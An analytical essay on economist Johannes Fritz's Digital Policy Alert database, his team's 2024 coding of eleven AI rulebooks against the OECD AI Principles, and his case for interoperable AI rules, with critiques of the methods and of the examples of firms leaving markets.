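# Johannes Fritz and the Digital Policy Alert: tracking and comparing the world's AI rules

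## From trade monitoring to a database of digital rules, 2020 to 2025

Johannes Fritz is an economist and the chief executive of the St.Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade, a non-profit foundation in Switzerland. He directs its Digital Policy Alert (DPA), a public database of the laws, regulations and enforcement actions that governments use to shape the digital economy. Artificial intelligence is one of the areas it covers. Since 2024 Fritz has written about AI repeatedly, usually with Tommaso Giardini, the database's associate director. Most of this writing is about how far national AI rules differ and what firms and regulators can do about the differences.

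Fritz has a doctorate from the University of St.Gallen and further training in computational text analysis and machine learning from the University of California at Berkeley, according to ProMarket's author page *Johannes Fritz*. The text analysis is relevant to his later work, much of which consists of sorting and comparing large quantities of legal writing. He is also a senior fellow at IMD, a business school in Lausanne. The OECD's speaker page *Johannes Fritz* lists lectureships in economic history, economic thought and digital trade at the universities of Bern and Fribourg and at Oxford's Saïd Business School.

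The DPA grew out of an older database about trade. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies promised not to turn protectionist. Simon Evenett, a professor of international trade at St.Gallen, launched the Global Trade Alert (GTA) in June 2009, partly to check whether they kept that promise. Official monitors already existed, but Evenett and Fritz (2022), in *Emergent Digital Fragmentation*, write that some governments put undue pressure on them and failed to supply accurate information in time. By 2016 the International Monetary Fund was crediting the GTA with the most comprehensive coverage of measures that discriminate against foreign trade or open it up, a remark the GTA still quotes on its website.

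For its first decade the GTA belonged to an institute of the university. Evenett, the university and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation created the Endowment on 25 November 2020 to give it a permanent home, according to the University of St.Gallen's *New Foundation created to take forward the work of the Global Trade Alert* (2020). The 2022 report dates the founding a year later, evidently by mistake. The GTA moved to the Endowment on 1 January 2021. Fritz was not a founder of the Endowment but became its chief executive. He had written the GTA's methods handbook with Evenett in 2020, and a press release from the University of St.Gallen (2022) describes him as the GTA's scientific head.

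### The case for a different kind of list

In March 2021, a month before the DPA opened to the public, Evenett and Fritz set out in *Mapping Policies Affecting Digital Trade* (2021) what a record of digital rules should contain. They complained that officials were regulating the digital economy with very little comparable evidence about what other governments had done. In their view, this evidence was scarce because digital trade touches many areas of law, so collecting the data takes years. Few academics will spend that long without the prospect of a breakthrough, and staff at international organisations get more credit for quick results.

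Evenett and Fritz critically reviewed the three existing collections. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had an index of restrictions on digital services, built from evidence on 37 types of policy. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a think tank in Brussels, had gathered more than 1,700 policies from 64 jurisdictions by December 2017 and then, as far as Evenett and Fritz could tell, stopped. The United States Trade Representative's yearly report on foreign barriers to American business draws heavily on complaints from American companies and leaves out the United States' own barriers.

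To compare the three sources, Evenett and Fritz sorted their entries under the same thirteen headings. For the years 2010 to 2020 they found 143 entries in the OECD's data, five-sixths of them in four types of policy. The American reports for 2015 to 2020 contained 116 entries concerning 40 governments. Rules on storing, using and transferring data were the most common in all three sources. Public procurement and online sales were more prominent in ECIPE's data, foreign investment and access to content in the American reports, and competition law in the OECD's data. Some entries had no date. Canada's only entry in the OECD data had no year of implementation, and Evenett and Fritz looked the rule up and found that it dated from 2000.

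The paper calls all three "form-based" because their compilers decide in advance which policy instruments count and then look for those. Such a list misses any instrument that governments invent later. None of ECIPE's thirteen types, for instance, is about AI. Evenett and Fritz add that a government could exploit a fixed list. Suppose the monitors watch for local storage requirements and limits on foreign ownership. A government could still shield a domestic payments company from a foreign rival by delaying the rival's licence application, and the monitors would miss it.

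This argument rests on incentives, and the paper gives no example of a government choosing a digital rule to stay off someone's list. Evenett and Fritz also concede in a footnote that the argument is weaker against the American reports, because companies can complain about anything they like. The simpler point, that a fixed list goes out of date as new instruments appear, doesn't depend on motives and seems to me too obvious to dispute.

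Their alternative was to filter policies by what they do. The GTA already worked that way with a single test: does this measure change how a government treats local firms relative to their direct foreign rivals? For digital policy Evenett and Fritz proposed four attributes, which they drew from the position papers and public statements of people trying to influence digital trade policy:

- even-handedness between domestic and foreign firms;
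- transparency in how the authorities apply the rule;
- conformity with international best practice;
- openness to comment from outsiders, foreign ones included, while the rule is still in draft.

They wanted to leave the analyst as little room for judgement as possible. The analyst would decide whether a law's text, once in force, would alter the relative position of local and foreign firms, not whether the law was "protectionist". For best practice, the analyst would check whether the law states that it follows a recognised standard. For transparency, the analyst could use the principles of the International Competition Network, a group of competition authorities, to check whether an agency gives timely notice of an investigation, discloses its evidence and explains its decisions. All four attributes come from trade policy, so they cover what a foreign supplier would want to know about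 a rule but show much less about whether the rule protects the people it is meant for.

Evenett and Fritz's template for recording a policy covers what, where, when, why and who, as well as the reliability of the source. It has more than 30 items, including the type of instrument, the economic activity, the trading partners affected, the stated purpose, the dates of any consultation and the official document. They also asked for a record of existing laws as well as new measures, and of where laws are absent. A trade database can do without both. It has no reason to list a tariff that nobody imposed, but a country with no data protection law has in effect made a choice that matters to the market.

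### How the tracker works

The DPA went public in April 2021. Evenett presented it that June in a webinar at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, and the organisers described it as an extension of the GTA to digital trade. Fritz and Giardini ran the team, which included nine other people in mid-2022. The Endowment's technology staff, under Patrick Buess, worked with them on the website.

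*The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025), last updated on 17 February 2025, sets out the rules of the database. The team looks for government action since 1 January 2020 that affects the digital economy. It covers legislatures, executives and courts, though court rulings qualify only if they have general implications. Software helps, but a person classifies each development and checks it against an official source, and every entry goes through a two-step review before publication. Each entry links to the official text so readers can check it too. Because the database relies on official sources, rules that officials apply without publishing will be hard to document. According to the 2021 paper, these are the rules that most needed a transparency test.

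The basic unit is the intervention, meaning one policy or regulatory change. Each dated step in an intervention is an event, such as a bill's introduction, a consultation, a vote, entry into force or repeal. New events are added to the same intervention as the policy develops. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker* gives totals of 23,243 events and 12,806 changes, so quoting the event total as the number of policies would nearly double the count.

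Analysts tag each intervention with the level of government, branch and body responsible for it. They also tag its policy area (such as data governance or competition), the policy instrument within that area, and the economic activity it targets.

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence is a good test of these tags because it does not fit them neatly. Delegates signed it on 4 April 2025 at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda. The Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* lists it as two interventions. One covers the Declaration's commitments on data. The other covers its commitments on AI governance, and the analysts filed it under "design and testing standards" with the instrument "Artificial Intelligence authority governance". Both have the status "adopted" and the African Union as the only implementer. In the table, the data entry, *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed Africa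 Declaration*, appears beside *Implemented Artificial Intelligence Policy Act including AI authority governance*, the entry for a binding law from the US state of Utah.

| Field | Africa Declaration (data entry) | Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Policy area | Data governance | Design and testing standards |
| Policy instrument | Data protection regulation | Artificial Intelligence authority governance |
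| Economic activity | ML and AI development | Cross-cutting |
| Level | Bi- or plurilateral agreement | Subnational |
| Branch and body | Executive, central government | Legislature, parliament |
| Dated steps | Adoption, 4 April 2025 | From a bill on 25 January 2024 to entry into force on 1 May 2024 |

The Utah entry illustrates the life cycle because a single intervention covers the law from bill to operation, including the state office for AI policy that the law created. The Declaration has only one event and may never have another.

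The tracker's tags can also mislead. The data commitments include a framework for African open datasets and open AI models, but they are tagged "data protection regulation", evidently the nearest available instrument. Someone searching for privacy rules will therefore find a promise to share data. Other parts of the Declaration fit neither entry's heading. *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025), a newsletter from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, lists a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, an Africa AI Council and shared computing infrastructure among the main commitments. The tracker lists one implementer, but *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025), in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, reports 54 signatories, including the African Union.

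A count of AI rules in this database measures regulatory topics more than laws, because a single text can produce several interventions. The database also has no single tag for AI. The economic activity recorded for Utah's act is "cross-cutting", so a search on "ML and AI development" alone would presumably miss it, even though the law has artificial intelligence in its title.

### What survived from the 2021 design

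Entries in the Digital Policy Alert still cover most of the reporter's questions, giving the title and content of a measure, the jurisdiction, the dates, the authority and the official source. The database also still records consultations, as events with their own dates. In late 2026, for example, it listed the closing date of a Bank of Ghana consultation on credit risk among its upcoming events. This partly covers the attribute of openness to comment, although a date alone doesn't show whether foreign firms could take part on equal terms.

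The other three attributes, which were central to the paper, are much harder to find. The Africa and Utah entries have no fields for whether a measure favours local firms, whether it conforms to an international standard or how transparently officials apply it. They also don't name affected trading partners or give the direction of the change. In the first year, the team could still sort changes by whether they were discriminatory. In the World Economic Forum's *How to improve digital economy regulation through increased transparency* (2021), the database's creators counted fewer than 50 openly discriminatory changes among the more than 700 proposed in 2021.

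The same article contains a good reason not to rely on that number. When a country has no large online platform of its own, the burden of its platform rules will fall on foreign companies even if the rules are worded neutrally. Evenett and Fritz had anticipated this difficulty in 2021, when they wrote that a tariff plainly hurts the foreign seller, but it can be hard to tell whether a new privacy right helps or hurts cross-border business. A test that works for tariffs doesn't apply neatly to privacy law, and probably not to AI law either.

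The finished database is more like the form-based collections than one would expect from the paper, since every entry sits under a named instrument. Unlike those collections, it has an open list of instruments, and Fritz and Giardini added one for government access to data in February 2025. The team also continues to record new measures each month, whereas ECIPE's collection had stopped. This answers the complaint that such collections go out of date reasonably well, but does less to fix the misfit in the Africa entry, where something new had to go under an old label.

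The database also records changes to rules rather than all the rules in force. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, before the record begins, so it should appear mainly through later steps such as new rules on data transfers. If a country has never passed a privacy law, the database has no entry showing that. Readers who want to know which rules are in force need another source, such as the Digital Trade Integration database, which covers 146 countries with 65 fixed indicators, according to *Global trends in digital trade policies and practices*. It also uses the form-based method, which lets it cover far more countries.

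The tracker has become more inclusive in one respect. For their 2022 report, Evenett and Fritz set aside high-level strategy statements, such as those on AI, and focused on tangible steps that governments had taken or were expected to take. The tracker now includes the African Union's AI strategy of June 2024, a white paper on AI and work, and declarations like the one from Kigali. Users can filter binding from non-binding measures, which is important for interpreting totals.

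### Which countries it covers

At first the team followed the G20 countries, the European Union's member states and institutions, and Switzerland. In *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert*, a talk given in July at the United Nations in Geneva, Giardini (2025) also listed six countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and eight in Africa. According to the Handbook, the African countries are Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya, Ethiopia, Egypt, Morocco and Algeria.

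This covers most of the world economy but only a minority of countries. Chile, Norway and New Zealand are not on the list, nor is most of Africa, Latin America or Central Asia. An empty search result for a country not on the list is not evidence that its government has done nothing. The late additions cause a similar problem for comparisons over time. If Kenya's entries multiply after 2024, part of the reason may be that analysts started tracking the country.

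### The OECD AI Principles

An entry in the tracker gives a rule's type, author and dates, but it doesn't show whether two governments that both demand transparency from AI developers are demanding the same thing. Fritz and Giardini needed a common framework to compare what the rules require, so they used the OECD AI Principles when they coded eleven AI rulebooks in 2024.

Governments agreed on these five principles at the OECD in May 2019 and updated them in May 2024. AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. It should respect human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. Those who build or run it should be transparent about it and able to explain its results. It should be robust, secure and safe. The people and organisations behind it should be accountable for how it works. The principles are not binding, and each government decides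 which obligations to impose, on whom, and with what penalty.

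## Comparing eleven AI rulebooks, April to July 2024

Two governments can endorse all five OECD principles and still write very different laws. In the spring of 2024, Fritz and Giardini's team coded the text of eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions to find out how much they differed. They published the results in short papers on 30 April and 3 May, a working paper on 15 May, and the full report, Giardini and Fritz's *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (2024), on 27 June.

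Giardini and Fritz conclude that AI rules diverge on three layers. Governments give the principles different weight, use different requirements to pursue the same principle, and differ in the details even when they use the same requirement. The working paper also offers a framework for judging where such differences might break the global AI market into regional blocs, according to its abstract on the Digital Policy Alert's website.

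### The eleven texts

| Jurisdiction | Texts | Status in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Canada, South Korea | One comprehensive AI bill each | Proposals |
| European Union | AI Act | Law, formally adopted in 2024 |
| China | Regulations on generative AI, on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar technology) and on recommendation algorithms | Binding regulations |
| United States | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Non-binding statement |
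| United States | Executive Order on AI | Presidential order, mainly instructing federal agencies |
| United States | AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Voluntary guidance |

Four of the eleven were bills that might never pass, and two were voluntary for companies. In a footnote to their July paper, *AI Transparency and Explainability*, Giardini and Fischer (2024) say that the texts differ in legal nature and in how far they have progressed, and that they included them all to provide a common language for AI rules. Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) likewise included both enacted and unenacted texts among the 129 they analysed from Europe, the United States and Canada in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*.

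The mixture of binding and non-binding texts works for an official drafting a law, who can learn as much from a Brazilian bill as from a Chinese regulation. But it will mislead a company asking what it must do in each country, especially in the United States, because a suggestion in NIST's voluntary framework counts as a requirement, just as a prohibition in the EU AI Act does. The sample also shows the texts as they stood in 2024, and some are now dated. For example, the federal AI policy that the White House set out in 2025 calls for a revision of NIST's framework, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

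### From a paragraph to a percentage

The team went through each rulebook paragraph by paragraph and tagged every provision with the regulatory requirement it contained. The final taxonomy has 74 requirements, such as content watermarking, testing and risk assessment. Each requirement belongs to a policy area, and the team matched each requirement to an OECD principle. For example, if a paragraph requires a developer to tell the authorities about an accident involving its system, the coder tags it "incident notification", which the team matched to the principle of robustness, security and safety. Counting a jurisdiction's tags then gives the share of its requirements that serve each principle.

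In their *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) justify the taxonomy with the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. AI law is new and its vocabulary unsettled, so legislators use different names for the same obligation. The coders therefore classify each provision by what it requires, whatever its name. Evenett and Fritz made a similar case in 2021 for sorting digital policies by what they do, but the coders now look at a rule's legal content rather than its effect on foreign competitors.

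Tagging the rulebooks still requires judgment. The taxonomy has separate entries for assessing, managing and monitoring risk, and two careful people could tag the same paragraph differently. Researchers who code texts often guard against this by having two people code the same sample separately and reporting how often they agree. The online papers on the eleven rulebooks give no such figure. This omission matters most for findings that depend on a handful of tags, because missing one paragraph can change whether a requirement is counted in six jurisdictions or all seven.

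The number of categories also varied. The handbook's introduction mentions 80 regulatory tools, the first short paper "over 70" requirements and the final report 74. Rounding may explain some of the difference, but 80 and 74 can't both be exact counts of the same list.

### Clairk

The team published its coding through Clairk, originally spelled CLaiRK, a set of online tools it built in the first half of 2024. Fritz and Giardini complained that governments publish their rules for the newest technology as PDF files, at best. With Clairk, a reader could select a requirement and see the relevant passages highlighted in each rulebook. The software could also match corresponding passages in two rulebooks and mark the differences in colour. The comparison relied on the team's tags, so a wrong tag could put two unrelated passages side by side.

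The third tool was a chatbot that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. It cited the passages so users could check them. Fritz and Giardini advertised it as highly accurate, though the page for the test version, Digital Policy Alert's *Clairk Chat BETA*, carries the usual warning that it can make mistakes. The chatbot also took questions in languages other than English, but worked from machine translations of the English text.

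Clairk later grew well beyond the eleven rulebooks. Digital Policy Alert's *Explore Clairk's document collection* lists 15 libraries, one of them called "Emerging AI Rulebooks", with 12 documents open to everyone and another 785 for registered users. The Digital Policy Alert now presents Clairk mainly as a way to follow new laws and enforcement, with daily updates from official sources. In the 2024 study, it was mainly useful because readers who doubted a tag could look up the paragraph behind it. This partly makes up for the missing agreement figure, although checking hundreds of tags by hand is a lot of work.

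### Which principles governments stress

The first layer compares the share of requirements that each jurisdiction devotes to each principle. The figures below come from *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024), except the EU's fairness share, which comes from their ProMarket article.

| OECD principle | Share of requirements |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Over 40 percent in the EU, over 30 percent in the United States |
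| Human rights and fairness | Over 30 percent in China, the highest anywhere; 15 percent in the EU |
| Robustness, security and safety | About 20 percent across jurisdictions |
| Transparency and explainability | Over 25 percent outside China, the EU and the United States |
| Inclusive growth | Slightly over 10 percent in the United States, where it is most prominent |

Fritz and Giardini call accountability a priority that every government shares. That conclusion depends heavily on how they match requirements to the OECD's principles. On 3 May 2024, three days after the first short paper came out, the OECD revised its principles and moved risk management from the safety principle to accountability. In response, *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) moved five requirements to accountability: risk assessment, disclosure, management, monitoring and notification.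 It also moved data security and incident notification to the safety principle.

Accountability's overall share then rose by 8 percentage points to 32 percent. In Canada and the United States it rose by 16 points. The safety principle's share fell by 7 points overall and by 19 in Canada. Giardini and Fritz attribute the shift to the many risk-related requirements in the rulebooks.

So accountability had 24 percent under the old matching, only slightly more than the 20 percent an even split among five principles would give. The American share, now over 30 percent, may have been below 20. The claim that governments put accountability first therefore depends partly on where the OECD files risk management. To their credit, Giardini and Fritz published the size of the change and updated the earlier papers on 25 June, two days before the full report. Comparisons between countries are somewhat more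 reliable than the ranking of principles, since the team applies the same matching to every country, but the Canadian and American figures changed by twice the average.

The percentages also don't measure strictness. A ban on a whole class of AI systems might take up one paragraph, while instructions for keeping technical records might take ten, so the instructions would weigh more in a count of provisions. To judge how heavily a government regulates AI, a reader needs to look at the penalties, the authority that imposes them, and whether a company must act before it releases a product or is only liable for harm afterwards. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, classifies rules by their enforcement and by this difference in timing, both of which a count of provisions leaves out.

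### Which requirements they use

For the second layer, the means governments choose, Fritz and Giardini (2024) found in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* that AI rules draw on ten existing policy areas. Over half of the requirements concern either regulatory compliance and transparency or design and testing standards. Consumer protection, data governance and content moderation come up less often, and competition, intellectual property and labour law each serve only one principle.

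Governments can use many of these areas to pursue a single principle. They use six for human rights and fairness, six for safety, and only three for transparency: regulatory compliance and transparency, consumer protection, and content moderation. Aligning "AI rules" with another country, which Fritz and Giardini compare to multidimensional chess, therefore requires negotiators to deal with several bodies of law, usually with a different regulator in charge of each.

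The seven jurisdictions share few requirements. The team recorded 744 applications of the 74 requirements, but only three requirements appear in all seven: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. Over a third appear in only one or two jurisdictions.

The team must have counted at least some requirements more than once within the same text, because counting each requirement once per rulebook could not produce a total of 744. Over a third of the 74 requirements, so at least 25, appear in no more than two jurisdictions. If those two were always China and the United States, with three texts each, these requirements could account for 25 × 6 = 150 applications. The three universal requirements could appear in all eleven texts, which adds 33. The remaining 46 appear in at most six jurisdictions, which have at most ten texts between them, and this adds up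 to 460. The maximum is therefore 643, and a realistic figure would be much lower, since this one assumes that nearly every requirement appears in all three Chinese and all three American texts.

Counting repeated provisions is legitimate, but it affects the percentages. If the overall share of 32 percent for accountability pools all 744 applications, long rulebooks count for more than short ones. A legislature that spreads its risk management rules over ten paragraphs will also seem to care more about risk than one that fits them into two. The overlap figures don't have this problem, because they depend only on whether a requirement appears in a jurisdiction at all.

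The finding that three of the 74 requirements are universal is real, but it depends heavily on how finely the taxonomy divides the rules, so it isn't a natural measure of how much the world agrees. Non-discrimination is one of the three. Fritz and Giardini point out that some governments give people a right to contest discriminatory output, while others prohibit discriminatory systems. If the taxonomy had listed these as two requirements, non-discrimination would probably not have been universal. Merging the various risk requirements into one would have had the opposite effect.

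A requirement missing from an AI rulebook may already exist in other laws. Eduardo Paranhos, a lawyer who heads the AI working group of the Brazilian Software Association, writes in an opinion piece for the World Trade Organization's report *Trading with Intelligence* (2024) that if an AI system causes a data breach in Brazil, the existing privacy law applies as it would to any other breach. He thinks existing laws could handle most of the situations that worry people about AI. A country that relied on them would have few requirements to count in a study of AI rulebooks, even if its companies faced much the same duties. Fritz and Giardini acknowledge the overlap in the ProMarket article, noting that Brazil and the EU are adding duties to report AI incidents on top of those already in their cybersecurity and data protection laws.

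### What the same requirement demands

The three layers in the paper of 3 May were principles, policy areas and requirements. By the final report, Giardini and Fritz had folded policy areas into the second layer and made the details of each requirement the third. This was an improvement, because rules with the same label can differ a good deal.

Their standard example is watermarking, which several governments require, but for different types of content. According to *AI Disclosures*, a review of such rules on the forum LessWrong, China's deep synthesis regulation requires providers to watermark deepfakes and label them conspicuously, while the American executive order told the White House budget office to issue guidance to federal agencies on reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label AI output. The EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text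 to mark the output so that machines can detect it, as the law firm Russell McVeagh explains in *Watermarking AI content*. An invisible mark could meet the EU requirement but not China's requirement for a conspicuous label. The American provision applied only to government agencies, so it required nothing of private developers.

The two July papers, neither of which Fritz co-wrote, took up this layer one principle at a time. Giardini and Fischer sorted the transparency requirements by how information reaches people. Watermarks are attached to the output. Disclosure rules oblige companies to provide information unprompted, for example that a customer is dealing with an AI system or how the system works. Information rights leave it to the user to ask. A government's choice among these instruments affects who gets the information. If it relies on information rights, the burden falls on people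 who may not know that an AI system made a decision about them.

Rules on information rights also differ in their details. In the ProMarket article, Fritz and Giardini praise Brazil's bill for specifying exactly what information a company must give, South Korea's for its detailed request procedure and the EU's Act for its exceptions. They treat these as three features a legislator could copy, and a company would have to comply with each one separately. Incident notification likewise takes separate compliance work, because the deadline, required content and recipient all vary.

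The second July paper, *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024), does the same for system safety, data security, testing, prohibitions, and registration and licensing. It starts from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a statement on AI safety joined by China, the EU and the United States, and finds that their national approaches to safety nevertheless diverge.

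This layer is the most persuasive of the three because a reader can check each example against the legal text without accepting a particular way of counting. It is also the hardest to summarise. The short papers give examples of differences but don't measure how many there are or how many would force a company to change its product, and some may be trivial. The World Trade Organization nevertheless adopted the whole scheme in *Trading with Intelligence*, where it cites the study as evidence that governments differ in priority, requirement and scope, "leading to unintended fragmentation". The coding establishes that the rules differ, but it can't establish that this leads to fragmentation, because that depends on how companies respond.

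### Fairness in China and the EU

The ProMarket article traces the principle of fairness through all three layers. China devotes over 30 percent of its requirements to fairness, while the EU devotes only 15 percent to it and over 40 percent to accountability. Both require non-discrimination and data protection to promote fairness, but Fritz and Giardini found that China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight.

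China and the EU address different kinds of discrimination. China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU bans some practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, it requires providers to prevent bias in the training data and to keep monitoring for discrimination. A developer could satisfy the Chinese rule on generative AI by filtering a chatbot's output, but this would not meet the EU's requirement on training data for high-risk systems.

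The example illustrates the third layer clearly, but it also shows why the first needs careful reading. China's share is twice the EU's, but China doesn't necessarily have more rules on fairness. If, hypothetically, the EU AI Act had 200 tagged provisions and the three Chinese regulations had 80 between them, the EU would have 30 provisions on fairness and China about 24.

"Fairness" is also a loose label for what the team counted. The OECD principle has been called "respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" since the 2024 revision, and China's content moderation rules count towards it. *When AI Rules Diverge*, a later comparison on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, describes China's approach as control of content in advance, enforced through duties on companies. Some of those duties protect people from discrimination, but others may limit what people can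 say, and under the revised principle even efforts against disinformation should respect freedom of expression. Part of China's 30 percent therefore measures how much the government regulates content, which is different from a commitment to fairness.

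## The case for interoperable AI rules, 2024 to 2026

In their 2024 ProMarket article, *Why Global Coordination is Necessary for Regulating AI*, Fritz and Giardini argue that differences between AI rules affect both what companies do and how well the rules work. They think that governments regulating AI without coordination will split the world market into regional blocks and get less safety and transparency from their own rules. They ask governments to make their rules interoperable, so that a firm or regulator can work across them even if the rules are not identical.

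### How extra rules could cost innovation

The economic argument starts from compliance costs. Every additional regime brings its own requirements, and the cost weighs most on small firms, which have fewer resources. Some firms respond by leaving certain markets, and customers there lose access to AI. Because other businesses increasingly use AI as an input, the losses build up over time. The large firms that can afford to operate in every market face less competition, and innovation slows worldwide. Fritz and Giardini blame uncoordinated regulation, not regulation itself.

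Suppose, to use invented numbers, that complying with any one country's AI law costs €1 million and that none of the work carries over to the next country. A firm in four markets must then spend another €1 million to enter a fifth. If it expects to earn €500,000 there, it stays out, while a firm that expects €50 million enters anyway. If 80 percent of the work carried over, the fifth market would cost €200,000 and both firms would enter. Interoperability is meant to raise that percentage. It doesn't reduce the first €1 million, which depends on how demanding the law is.

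The example assumes that compliance costs the same whatever a firm's size, but legislators can vary the cost. *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination* (Evenett, Fritz and Giardini, 2023) cites the British government's estimates for its online safety bill: 7.5 percent of turnover for the platforms with the greatest reach and risk, and 1.9 percent for the rest. The paper uses these figures to show how expensive compliance is, and asks what would happen if several countries followed Britain. But by the same estimates, the law would cost the platforms with the widest reach a larger share of their turnover.

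Different rules don't always drive firms away, either. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out that European and American consumer protection laws differ, yet companies sell similar products in both places with different warranties and disclosures. They expect firms to leave when the rules are very far apart and the product depends on scale. AI models depend on scale because they are expensive to build, but splitting up the market would harm them less than it would harm social media, where users want to reach people in other countries.

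Digital firms can leave a market more cheaply than traditional firms can, and the 2023 essay is more precise than the ProMarket article about why they leave. Compliance may cost too much. A rule may threaten the business model, as caps on app store commissions do. Or a firm may be unsure what a rule means, as happened when a court ruling made the legal status of data transfers from the EU to the United States unclear. Only the first reason depends on rules differing between countries. Even if every country had the same law, that law could be strict enough to threaten a business model or too vague for firms to know what it requires.

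### Did companies leave because rules differ?

Fritz and Giardini give four examples to show that the AI market is already fragmenting. Meta and Apple each held back AI products in the EU, OpenAI left China in 2024, and Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese App Store. A reader can test each example by asking whether the company would have acted differently if every other country had had the same rule.

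Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles text, images, audio and video, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), its problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the AI Act. Meta had received an order in June to pause training on Europeans' data, followed by dozens of questions from privacy regulators. heise online's *Meta* described it as unclear whether the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms, was responsible.

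Britain's data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR, but Meta planned to launch the model there because, it said, it faced less uncertainty from regulators. Aligning the legal texts would therefore not have helped. Meta continued to offer its text-only models in the EU, so it withheld a product but did not leave the market.

DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported that Apple's reason was the DMA, and Fritz and Giardini acknowledge this when they mention "antitrust regulations". The DMA obliges certain platforms to work with rivals' products, which is also called interoperability but concerns devices and software, not laws. The duty covered Apple's operating systems for phones and tablets but not its Mac system, and Fortune (2024) reported that European Mac users would get the AI features after all. A law on AI would presumably have affected all three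 devices.

The features reached European iPhones in April 2025. In June 2026 Apple announced that the DMA would delay its new Siri AI on phones and tablets in the EU. The European Commission had rejected two proposals from Apple, and the delay has no end date, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The DMA is still an obstacle for Apple, but changing AI rules would not remove it.

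The Chinese examples are harder to judge. Fritz and Giardini say Apple removed the apps because of China's new rules, but those rules are enough to explain the removal, whatever other governments require. They give no reason for OpenAI's exit. Geopolitics is an obvious candidate, since a post on Völkerrechtsblog describes how China and the United States have both restricted technology transfers.

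An example they do not use is closer to AI law. In 2024 OpenAI held back a ChatGPT feature in the EU, reportedly because of the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the ban applies only in workplaces and education, which made this explanation doubtful. OpenAI announced on 22 October that it would release the feature across the EU.

Companies' explanations also call for some caution because companies have an interest in weaker rules. Lancieri and colleagues discuss the Apple and Meta decisions, along with lobbying, as part of companies' pushback against EU regulation.

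None of the four examples shows a company leaving a market because AI rules differ between countries. The European examples fit the 2023 essay's other two reasons better, because Meta complained of uncertainty and Apple objected to opening its products to rivals. However, the effect that worries Fritz and Giardini most would be hard to see in the news, because a small firm that never enters a market has no departure to report. A survey of small AI firms would be a much better test than a list of decisions by three of the largest.

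### Notices and labels

Second, Fritz and Giardini claim that divergence defeats aims that governments share. Governments require incident notification so that authorities and the people affected learn of a failure quickly and someone can limit the damage. But if an AI malfunction leaks personal data in both Brazil and the EU, the company may owe separate notices under AI, cybersecurity and data protection rules in each place, up to six in all. Fritz and Giardini fear that it will spend its resources on notices instead of fixing the problem.

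This is plausible, especially for a small company where the same few people do both jobs, but they give no figures on how long the notices take. Much of the problem is also domestic. If Brazil and the EU agreed to accept a common AI notice, the company would still have to send five notices, down from six. Either government could combine its own three notices without an international agreement.

The other example is labels on AI content. Governments often require disclosure only in particular contexts, such as deepfakes or high-risk systems, and ordinary users rarely know which ones. People used to seeing labels may assume that anything without one was made by a human. These contexts also differ between countries, so someone who follows media from several countries has even less idea what a missing label means.

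This problem, too, begins within a single country. If every government required labels only on deepfakes, the rules would match, but users could still mistake unlabelled AI text for human writing. Fritz and Giardini cite no research on how people react to labels, so it is unclear how much the differences between countries add to the confusion.

### Crosswalks and mutual recognition

Fritz and Giardini think a universal AI rulebook is neither realistic nor desirable, because countries have competing interests and different values. They want governments to make their different rules work together instead. Their example is a crosswalk, a document that matches the items in one framework with those in another. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the American standards institute NIST made one linking AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems, to NIST's AI Risk Management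 Framework.

In principle, a company that has completed an item under one framework can use the crosswalk to find the matching items in the other. For instance, if it has documented how it checked a model for bias, it can reuse that record and concentrate on the items that have no match. The crosswalk doesn't change either framework, and because companies use the frameworks voluntarily, it doesn't oblige a regulator to accept anything.

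Binding laws are harder to match. If a crosswalk only paired the Chinese and EU watermarking rules, a company could wrongly conclude that an invisible mark satisfied both. The crosswalk would need to record the differences in detail, and Clairk's side-by-side comparisons could help with that. Fritz and Giardini present Clairk and the DPA's tracker as tools for this purpose.

A crosswalk also falls short of the definition of interoperability that Fritz and Giardini had used with Evenett in their 2023 essay. They called rules "coherent" if they avoid inconsistent or conflicting demands, and reserved "interoperability" for coherent rules with some form of mutual recognition. Under mutual recognition, Brazil's regulator would accept compliance with an EU rule as compliance with Brazil's equivalent. That could spare a company the second procedure, whereas a crosswalk only makes it easier to prepare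 for. The "bridges" of 2024 could mean either, and the difference greatly affects how much money companies would save.

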